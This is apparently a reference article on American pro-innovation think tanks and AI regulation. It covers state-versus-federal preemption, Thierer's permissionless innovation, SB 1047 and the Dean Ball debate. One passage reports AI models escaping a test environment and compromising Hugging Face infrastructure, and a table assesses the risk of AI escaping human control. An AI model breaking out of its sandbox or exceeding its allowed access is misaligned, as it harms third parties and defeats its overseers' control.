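# Pro-innovation and deregulatory think tanks in US AI policy

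## The organizations and the dispute over AI rules

Eight American policy organizations have made much of the public case for letting companies build and sell artificial intelligence (AI) without first getting government approval. They are the Cato Institute, the Mercatus Center, the R Street Institute, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Abundance Institute. Most are based in or near Washington, though the Abundance Institute is in Salt Lake City. Supporters tend to call them pro-innovation and critics tend to call them deregulatory, though "deregulatory" fits some much better than others.

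The two sides disagree about whether developers of the most powerful AI systems should have legal duties before any harm occurs, and whether the states or the federal government should write any rules. Congress has passed no general AI law, and state legislators are moving ahead without one. In Frazier, Thierer and Patja's *Adam Thierer on the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2025), a podcast episode from the legal outlet Lawfare, Adam Thierer of R Street counted more than 900 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. He called this a complete reversal of early internet policy, which the federal government led. Critics of the trend call the result a patchwork, meaning many differing state laws that apply to the same product. Most bills die, so the count overstates the burden, but it does show that most of the legislative activity is in the states.

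Defenders of state action think the complaint about a patchwork of state laws rests on a false comparison. According to the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Thierer and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, the realistic alternative to state laws is almost no lasting federal law.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, and the organizations' analysts interpret the result differently. In the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer expects investigations and subpoenas from the new majority but no comprehensive AI law, and therefore more state legislation. Londono (2026) is more hopeful in Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reasoning that a modest bill has a chance because any bill must survive the veto of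 a president who favors light regulation. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, describes two possible coalitions in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to slow AI development, or pragmatists in both parties could work together to speed its adoption. Congress's record since 2023 supports Thierer's forecast.

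### Frontier models and federal testing

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers single them out because they might cause mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, as Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), published by ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. Maldonado worries about how lawmakers define these models, since a broad definition puts needless duties on fairly harmless ones.

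Legislators have usually used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The most common figure is 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). Engineers estimate the total by counting about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. The threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can calculate the total in advance. But computation is only a proxy for danger, and a later model may be more capable while using less of it.

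People who want fewer rules can also use a threshold. On the Lawfare podcast, Thierer floated 10^24, a hundred times lower, to define which models the states should leave alone.

Many of the eight organizations prefer use-based regulation, which governs what people do with AI, in lending or medicine for instance, rather than how developers build models. Nearly all eight object to licensing, which would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes further and would ban superintelligence. In the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Thierer and Nicholas Thielman condemned the bill as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computation.

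The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government. It works by agreement with developers and cannot stop a release on its own authority. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. A few months earlier, Thierer had predicted roughly that the institute would get a new name and that its powers would be limited to "soft law", meaning coordination and voluntary standards.

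### What states and Congress may each regulate

American states have broad power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. They police fraud, protect consumers, license doctors and lawyers, regulate insurance and use zoning to decide where data centers can be built. The federal government has only the powers the Constitution lists, but one of them, the power to regulate commerce between states and with other countries, covers most AI products. In practice, only the federal government controls exports, but a chatbot sold nationwide can fall under federal law and the laws of all fifty states at once.

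Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by barring states from enforcing certain laws, or by implication, when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state ones. The exact wording matters. The White House's 2026 proposal uses the phrase "undue burden", which an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes as borrowed from other areas of law and without a settled meaning in preemption cases. Courts would therefore have to define it.

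The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, notes that past Congresses typically replaced the state laws they preempted with a federal rule. It adds that, under Supreme Court rulings, Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme also regulates the private actors in it. Both points bear directly on the learning-period moratorium, Thierer's proposal for a fixed period in which states may not enforce AI-specific laws. His precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred states from imposing certain taxes on internet access for a few years. Congress later made the ban permanent. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, describes a second attempt at AI preemption after the first was defeated in Congress. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered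 adding it to the annual defense bill. In January 2026, a coalition again asked Congress for a limited period of preemption (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

Because a president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, President Trump's December 2025 order relies on funding and lawsuits. It directs the commerce secretary to identify state AI laws that conflict with national policy and to withhold some federal broadband funds from states that have such laws, according to the DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*. The lawsuits had an early success against Colorado's AI Act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the state agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked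 enforcement three days after that.

The bills in Congress differ mainly in how openly they preempt state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override those laws, in the last of seven recommendations. The Free State Foundation welcomed the recommendations in its paper *White House to Congress* (2026). According to the Cato Institute's summary, the plan would still leave some areas to the states, including child protection, fraud, consumer protection and zoning. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published a 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act, in which preemption is narrower and temporary. A bill from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell would write CAISI into law and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices. In an article for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), Jung reads the Young-Cantwell bill as implicitly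 preempting state laws. That reading seems doubtful, because voluntary practices do not normally displace state laws.

### How think tanks work

An American think tank is a nonprofit whose researchers study public policy and press for particular policies. Its staff write papers and op-eds, brief legislators' aides, testify at hearings and file comments when an agency asks for public views. Some draft model bills for legislators to introduce, and some leave for government posts and take their drafts and contacts with them.

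The White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include, and two Abundance Institute analysts replied on March 14, 2025, with *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith 2025). The comment carries a notice that the government may reuse its contents without attribution, which illustrates how hard it is to trace a think tank's influence. IFP also replied, and Frazier singled out its reply as unusually concrete. It contained dozens of recommendations, including a large research program on how AI models work internally, easier visas for AI talent and special zones for building data centers. Neil Chilson testified in the House on April 1. His biography for the hearing, *About Neil* (2025), lists an earlier post at the Federal Trade Commission.

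Some of the same people have worked at several of these organizations. Thierer spent 12 years at Mercatus before moving to R Street in 2022, and worked at Cato earlier, according to the R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, previously directed technology policy at Mercatus, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Christopher Koopman*. Both founders of IFP were Mercatus fellows. Frazier has held posts at Cato and Abundance at the same time, as the Cato Institute (2026) announced in February. Agreement among several of the eight organizations is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their judgments were independent.

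### Charities, advocacy groups and super PACs

All eight are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. In return, the law places two main restrictions on their political activity. They may not take part in election campaigns at all, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work (Chung, 2024, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*).

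"Substantial" has no fixed meaning unless the charity opts for a numerical test, which few do. Under that test, it may spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $10 million budget could spend $650,000 on lobbying, and one with a $17 million budget could spend the full $1 million.

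The definition of lobbying probably matters more than the limits. It covers urging legislators to support or oppose legislation, and urging the public to press them to do so. As Chung explains, it generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, and contacts with executive agencies about matters other than legislation. Most of a think tank's ordinary work falls into those exceptions, but asking a legislator to sponsor a model bill does not.

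A "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and may campaign as long as campaigning is not its primary activity. Some charities have a 501(c)(4) sister organization. The Foundation for American Innovation's *About* says that FAI does research and education while a separate body, FAI Action, does the lobbying, and that gifts to FAI Action are not deductible as charitable contributions. Charities and 501(c)(4) organizations generally do not have to publish their donors' names, though FAI lists many of its own.

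None of the eight organizations is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums to help elect or defeat candidates. The FEC's *Types of nonconnected PACs* lists corporations and labor unions among the permitted contributors. Super PACs may not give money to candidates or parties. They must report their donors, but the original source of the money can stay hidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

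### The eight organizations

Cato, Mercatus and R Street come from the libertarian and free-market tradition. The Cato Institute was founded in 1977, and its mission statement includes limited government. Mercatus is a research center at George Mason University. All three are closely associated with permissionless innovation, the principle that new technologies should be allowed by default and harms dealt with as they appear. They do not oppose every rule, though. Huddleston (2026), in *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, wants Congress to prevent a patchwork of state laws and also to consider safeguards on the government's own use of AI.

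ITIF and AEI are established institutions of the center and center-right. Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006, and Castro succeeded him as president in May 2026 (ITIF 2026). ITIF has long favored active government support for industry, such as a national manufacturing strategy, which strict libertarians would reject. AEI is the oldest of the eight, and its scholars range from free-market economists to China hawks.

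FAI belongs to the "tech right", conservatives who see technology as a source of national strength and want a government able to use it. It began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and took its present name in 2023. Its staff may disagree with each other in public, and it generally takes no institutional position. IFP grew out of progress studies, a movement that studies what makes science and industry advance and how policy could speed them up. The Abundance Institute, the newest, is an advocacy organization founded after ChatGPT's release. Koopman is quoted in the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* as saying that it speaks for "businesses, industries, and innovators that don’t exist yet".

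"Deregulatory" describes Cato, Mercatus, R Street and Abundance reasonably well, but it fits IFP poorly, since IFP's *Emerging Technology* page features a paper on how much more CAISI needs to do its job. The groups also disagree about export controls, the government's limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking tools abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* recounts that in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that the controls pushed Chinese buyers toward Huawei. Mark Dalton makes a similar case in the R Street Institute's *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*. Chilson has opposed a bill to tighten the limits, and Sobolik, of the Hudson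 Institute, criticized him for it. IFP and leading FAI staff have supported the controls.

The table gives typical positions. A dash marks a subject on which no typical position stands out.

| Organization | Founded | Tradition | People on AI | State AI laws | Federal testing | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato | 1977 | Libertarian | Jennifer Huddleston, Juan Londoño | Prefers one light federal framework | Wary of mandates | Skeptical of controls |
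| Mercatus | 1980 | Free-market | Adam Thierer (to 2022), Dean Ball (to 2025) | Prefers existing law | — | — |
| R Street | 2012 | Free-market | Adam Thierer, Mark Dalton | Preemption or a moratorium | Voluntary standards | Loosen controls |
| AEI | 1938 | Center-right | Will Rinehart | Scholars critical; no house position | No house position | No house position |
| ITIF | 2006 | Centrist, pro-industry | Daniel Castro | Preemption | Voluntary, national | Controls backfire |
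| FAI | 2014; refounded 2023 | Tech right | Samuel Hammond, Dean Ball (joined 2025) | No house position | Leading staff in favor | Leading staff favor controls |
| IFP | 2022 | Progress studies | Tim Fist, Janet Egan | — | Expand CAISI | Favors controls |
| Abundance | 2024 | Post-2023 advocacy | Neil Chilson | Preemption; also writes model state laws | No prior approval | Opposes tighter limits |

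### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties for models above 10^26 operations.
- September 29, 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, California's first frontier-model bill.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes the Biden order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
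- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- March 20, 2026: The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws.
- April 2026: A federal court blocks enforcement of Colorado's AI Act.
- June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan publish the draft Great American AI Act.
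- September 2026: Sanders and Casar introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress.

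## Permissionless innovation: the case against regulating in advance

Much of the opposition to AI laws among the eight organizations rests on permissionless innovation, a doctrine older than today's AI. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, a short book for the Mercatus Center, argued that inventors generally should not need officials' approval before they release something new. The opposing view is the precautionary principle, under which government restricts a technology until its developers show that it is safe enough.

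The doctrine mainly concerns the burden of proof, which Thierer places on whoever wants to restrict a new technology. They must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He does not claim that new technologies are safe. In the revised *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) adds that this is an aspiration, not an absolute rule, and that a precautionary policy may sometimes pass a strict comparison of costs and benefits. The book's case studies cover drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and similar products, but none is about AI as such, so applying the doctrine to frontier models takes some further argument.

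### The argument, step by step

Thierer argues that regulators cannot know what people will do with a technology, so a rule written early will forbid uses that nobody has thought of yet. His best example is the internet, which the government closed to commercial use until the early 1990s. A 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial email over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. Thierer writes that the officials behind the ban meant well but probably could not imagine what an open network would produce. He takes a broader point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that a society that insists on knowing how every experiment will turn out cannot run any, and so never finds ways to reduce the dangers it already lives with.

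Advocates of permissionless innovation often cite early aviation. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* quotes Thierer as saying that a strict precautionary principle would have banned planes, trains and cars, which were all risky at first. A speaker on a Cato Institute podcast about AI makes the same point, saying that no regulator told Orville Wright which way to put his flaps. The example has limits, however, because Congress introduced federal licensing of pilots and aircraft in 1926, and airliners today need government certification before they carry passengers.

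The harm done by a bad rule is also hard to see. Thierer draws here on Frédéric Bastiat, a 19th-century French economic writer who complained that people count the visible effects of a policy and ignore the invisible ones. When officials approve a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified, but when a rule stops a company from developing a useful one, the patients it would have helped never find out. Thierer's evidence on medicine is mainly testimony. A venture capitalist described running away from any business plan that needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called health a painful business to be in because of regulation. This shows that some investors stayed away, but not how much patients lost as a result. Bastiat's point also applies to good rules, since nobody sees the accidents they prevent.

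Rules tend to protect established companies. A large company can easily absorb a $1 million legal review that may put a start-up with five employees out of business. Thierer accuses many established companies of playing on fears about new products to defend old ones. He cites the taxicab commissions that tried to keep out Uber and Lyft.

Thierer would rely first on existing law. Under tort law, a company may sell a risky product without asking permission, but it must pay for the damage if it loses in court, which gives it a reason to make the product safer. Contract law holds companies to their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and against unfair ones if the injury is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and the benefits do not outweigh it. Insurance can reinforce these laws, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents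 charges careless companies more. *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (Chisholm, 2026) applies the same thinking to AI. Where government still has to act, Thierer generally prefers disclosure requirements to restrictions, which leaves more room than one might expect for laws that make frontier developers publish their safety practices.

Finally, society can correct its mistakes. People adapt to new technologies, courts decide actual cases, and legislators who wait can base rules on evidence. The learning-period moratorium that Thierer later promoted at R Street applies this reasoning to state AI laws.

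The rest of the argument depends heavily on that last step. A wrong guess about a photo-sharing app does little harm because someone can fix it. But if a mistake can't be fixed, regulators' ignorance is no longer a good reason to wait, because they would learn too late.

### The internet precedent

Thierer's main historical evidence is American internet policy in the 1990s. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 as part of the Telecommunications Act, shielding websites from most liability for what their users post. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, which said that the private sector should lead and that any necessary rules should be "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple". Thierer credits these decisions with much of what followed, including online shopping, search engines and social networks. He doubts that sites such as Wikipedia,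 Yelp and YouTube could have survived the lawsuits they would have faced without Section 230.

The comparison between AI and the early internet fits applications much better than frontier models. People use AI for almost everything, nobody can list the uses in advance, and a small company can build a product on top of it cheaply. Thierer celebrates amateur coders and dorm-room bloggers, but very few organizations can afford to train a frontier model. The dangers differ too. In 1997 people worried about fraud, pornography, piracy and privacy on the web, but few expected a website to help someone kill thousands of people.

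Internet policy in the 1990s was also less hands-off than the word "permissionless" suggests. In 1998 Congress passed laws on children's online privacy and digital copyright. Thierer wants courts to handle harms after they occur, but Section 230, the statute he praises most, keeps many of those harms out of court. AI developers may not get the same protection, because Section 230 covers material that someone else provides, and a chatbot composes its own answers. If courts read the law that way, AI companies will face more liability than internet platforms did. That would strengthen the argument that existing law can handle AI harms, but it would also make the internet a weaker precedent.

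Critics also dispute how well the 1990s policy turned out. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that the government left problems unregulated in the markets AI now depends on, such as cloud computing, search, app stores and the trade in personal data, and that this led to concentrated markets and opaque companies. The paper compares this to "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder. Thierer treats stretching old statutes to cover new industries as the solution, but Ramzanali and Lenhart consider it part of the problem and want Congress to create a new expert agency.

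Both accounts could be right, since the same policy may have produced both fast growth and weak control over what grew. Neither side can be very confident about how large the policy's effect was. The United States also had deep capital markets, strong research universities and a huge domestic market with one main language, and any of these might explain part of its lead over Europe.

### Thierer's exceptions and frontier AI

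Readers of the 2014 edition most often asked when it does make sense to regulate first, so Thierer added an answer in 2016. He notes that governments rightly restrict the possession of uranium and bazookas. He would accept at least a light version of the precautionary principle where a harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A table in the book adds a fifth test, that the harm be highly probable. He thinks precaution generally makes no sense for harms that are improbable, psychological, distant, reversible or trivial.

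Thierer does not say whether a danger must pass all five tests, but his own example suggests that it need not. Any particular owner of uranium is very unlikely to build a bomb, and governments restrict uranium because of what would happen if one did. If improbable disasters can qualify, the exception is much wider than it first appears.

For frontier AI, the answer depends on which danger one has in mind. The table gives a rough assessment.

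| Thierer's test | Hacking with AI | Biological attack with AI | AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | Yes, on a small scale | Unknown | Disputed |
| Tangible | Yes, if it hits power or hospitals | Yes | Depends on what the AI does |
| Immediate | Yes | Possibly | Unclear |
| Irreversible | Mostly not | Yes, in lives lost | Possibly |
| Catastrophic | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

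Hacking is now the least hypothetical of these risks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm was real, but engineers can usually repair such damage, so it passes some of Thierer's tests and fails others.

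Even skeptics find AI's biological risks harder to dismiss. Dean Ball of FAI doubts that AI threatens human existence, and he gave Representative Don Beyer three reasons in the comments on Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that researchers have made more progress than many expected at getting AI systems to do what people intend. He also argued that no single system will know everything, because useful information is scattered and companies will insist on walling off their own data. His third reason was that greater intelligence is very valuable for solving practical problems, but not infinitely so. The one exception he makes is that an AI might design a weapon that could wipe out humanity, and he supports strong biosecurity partly for that reason.

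Ball's point about scattered information seems the weakest of these. A system can do enormous damage without knowing everything, and the July incident showed that developers cannot always keep a system within the limits they set.

### When a precautionary rule pays for itself

The two sides disagree about how likely a disaster is and how much it would cost, as a calculation with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a rule for frontier developers costs $2 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If that chance is 4 percent without the rule, the expected loss is $4 billion a year, and the rule saves $2 billion of it, exactly what the rule costs. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even at a yearly chance of only 0.4 percent.

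In general, the break-even chance is the rule's yearly cost divided by the size of the harm times the share of the risk that the rule removes:

break-even chance = cost ÷ (share of risk removed × size of harm)

Thierer's invisible costs add to the first number, the cost of the rule. If the rule also prevents $8 billion a year of useful products, its total cost is $10 billion, and the break-even chances rise to 20 percent and 2 percent. A rule that costs $2 billion but removes only a tenth of the risk has the same break-even chances. Supporters of regulation therefore have to show both that the danger is real and that the rule would work.

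Whether the original rule is justified depends heavily on whether the harm is reversible. A $20 billion loss that people can repair within a year would justify the rule only if its yearly chance were at least 20 percent. If the damage is permanent and costs $20 billion every year, the total is about $400 billion in today's money at a 5 percent discount rate, and the break-even chance drops to 1 percent.

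People who accept this arithmetic can still reach opposite conclusions, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the probability well. Some early supporters of frontier rules, writing in Lawfare after the international AI safety summit of November 2023, thought the next generation of models was likely enough to have dangerous capabilities that "targeted regulation" was warranted. For a trillion-dollar harm, "likely enough" could mean well under 1 percent. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would reject the same rule without making a logical error.

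Because it averages outcomes, the calculation also treats a certain loss of $2 billion as equal to a small chance of ruin, though many people would pay extra to avoid ruin. It is no help with human extinction, which has no agreed dollar value.

### Irreversible harm, entrenchment and slow courts

The most serious objection to the doctrine is that people cannot learn from mistakes that kill them. Thierer partly concedes this with his exceptions, but he also replies, drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) applies this reply to AI, arguing that the capabilities that help attackers also help defenders, so rules that slow the spread of AI could leave many people without protection. The argument is fairly convincing for hacking, because the model that finds a flaw can often help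 fix it. It is weaker for biology, because defenders may need months to develop and distribute a vaccine, and an attacker can act in the meantime.

Liability deters carelessness poorly when the possible harm exceeds what a developer can pay. A developer with $100 billion in assets can pay at most a tenth of a $1 trillion loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Insurers limit what they will cover, which leaves much of the gap open. A law could require developers to carry more insurance, but that would be a rule imposed before any harm, which is what Thierer hopes to avoid. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, counts the gravest AI risks among externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) and argues that markets handle these poorly. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, explains economists' more general worry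 that unregulated markets may not push research at the best speed or in the best direction for society.

Another objection concerns timing. David Collingridge described the problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody knows yet what will go wrong. By the time the problems are obvious, people and companies depend on the technology and controlling it has become expensive. In Ramzanali and Lenhart's history of the internet, for example, search engines and app stores were much easier to regulate before a few companies dominated them.

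Opponents of early regulation reply that rules get entrenched too. Tyler Cowen, an economist and Mercatus's faculty director, thinks AI could stay lightly regulated for now, partly because later rules may become excessive, according to EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026), but he offered no data. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast about global risks, that early rules could lock in a bad outcome. There are many historical examples of both problems, so a general preference for acting early or late is hard to defend.

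Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose a way around the dilemma: avoid overregulating in the short term while building up government's ability to understand AI and respond to it. The proposal would spend money on reducing the ignorance Thierer points out, and would require little of developers now. But if the first disaster is irreversible, even well-prepared officials will act too late to prevent it.

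Courts can also take years to decide a product-liability case, while frontier models go out of date in months. A developer may therefore have replaced a model several times before a judge rules on it. Ball himself says, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that a new model earns its best returns in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

Thierer answers that companies fear lawsuits long before a verdict. He points to the class actions that follow data breaches, and quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who found that courts have generally handled new products well. But the company and the victims in a data breach can usually be identified, while an AI harm may involve the company that trained the model, another that built a product on it and a user who misused it. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer may never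 learn who the user was. Proving who caused the harm could take longer than deciding what the law requires. Regulators are often slow too, as Thierer's complaints about the FDA show.

### Dean Ball and the break with laissez-faire

The argument over these exceptions has now divided the camp. On April 19, 2026, The Economist published *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) by Ball, a former Trump White House adviser. Ball opened with Mythos, a model that Anthropic had decided not to release generally because of its hacking abilities. He acknowledged that some people doubted Mythos was so dangerous. But JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft had all joined Anthropic's effort to fix the flaws the model found, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had urgently called in bank leaders. Companies and officials with a lot to lose evidently took the danger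 seriously, though this does not prove that Anthropic was right.

Ball wants government mostly to respond to problems as they emerge, even though he expects enormous change. He told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". In the same interview, he called AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. According to Wiblin, Ball also thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years.

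The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) describes Ball's light-touch approach as mainly two positions. Government should test frontier models for catastrophic cyber and biological capabilities before release, through voluntary agreements with developers, and it should not set up an "FDA for AI" that decides which models may go on sale. But Ball and two FAI colleagues also led an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records. Such a law would apply before anyone was hurt, which makes it precautionary in Thierer's sense. It would place the duty on the companies that could turn a dangerous design into a physical object, rather than on everyone who builds or uses a model.

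In The New York Times, Ball and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, called for "appropriate guardrails" against catastrophic risk. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* describes the reaction among Ball's former allies in the "e/acc" (effective accelerationism) movement, which wants AI to develop as fast as possible. Their reaction is a little surprising, since Ball still says he opposes almost all AI regulation. Others in the pro-market camp disagreed more mildly. In *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip*, AEI's Pethokoukis (2026) accepts that Mythos changed the political debate but denies that it changed the right answer. His "report card" does not sound far from the testing that Ball wants.

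Stout replied to Ball in more detail, objecting that people in this debate tend to treat AI as one thing. Stout would aim rules at specific misuses and at access to the most dangerous capabilities, perhaps with identity checks like those banks run on customers. He distrusts the proposal for independent verification organizations, which are private auditors licensed by government to check whether AI systems meet safety goals. The companies they assess would pay them, as bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies, and a licensed auditor still needs a state to back it up. These worries are fair, but identity checks would also apply before any harm, so Stout's alternative would partly regulate in advance too.

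Economists close to the movement do not all share its position either. Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, reports with evident disapproval that Cowen and his George Mason colleague Alex Tabarrok signed a 2026 open letter on AI titled "We Must Act Now", alongside Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman. Cowen remained unenthusiastic about regulation after signing, and in October he predicted that AI rules would become excessive.

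By the summer Ball was more worried about too much government than too little. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* quotes his complaint that federal policy had gone from "implausibly libertarian" to "increasingly draconian and opaque" within weeks, as officials began to decide who could use the newest models. He argued that every week of delay cuts into the short period in which developers recover their costs. Ball has since taken a job at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in that argument, though he made it before FAI announced the move.

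In principle, Ball has not moved very far from Thierer, whose 2016 exceptions already allow for catastrophic and irreversible harms. They differ mainly over the facts, because Ball thinks the risks from hacking and biology are serious enough for government to act on now. Even Cato's Londono wants a light-touch law that "addresses core concerns". Ball's harder problem is a developer that refuses to be tested. CAISI has agreements with all five leading American labs, according to FAI. As long as they cooperate, a voluntary system may find most of what a compulsory one would. But it cannot force a company to take part, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

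## Objections to rules for frontier models

Opponents of laws aimed at frontier models make five main objections. They want government to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies build it. They say that compute thresholds go out of date, that liability for other people's misuse would stop developers from releasing open-weight models, and that licensing protects large companies from competitors. They also call the risks speculative. All five objections came up in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, and some have held up much better than others.

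### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The version that reached the governor would have required a developer to secure a model against theft before training it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model.

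An outside auditor would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model with $100 million in training computation, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

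In June 2024, staff of the Abundance Institute, R Street and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation joined other free-market groups in asking legislators to rewrite or withdraw California's SB 1047. Chilson, Stout, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter*, objected first that developers would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it. This objection soon largely stopped applying, because the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) proposed that same month to delete the provision at issue, the "limited duty exemption". The final bill asked for "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

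The committee's analysis called the requirements "not onerous" because they applied only to very expensive models and broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* accuses some opponents of making false claims, including about which developers the bill covered. Other objections were fair. Dean Ball, then at Mercatus, complained in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill mandated safety standards that "simply do not exist". A developer would have had to guess what a court might later consider reasonable.

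Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions. The first objection implies that the bill was too narrow, while the second implies that it was too broad. Newsom agreed that there was a problem to solve, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted any law to rest on better evidence.

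### The disclosure laws and the Illinois audits

Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI scientist who had opposed SB 1047. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group mostly recommended the policies he had just vetoed, but left out any serious discussion of liability. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also left out liability, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

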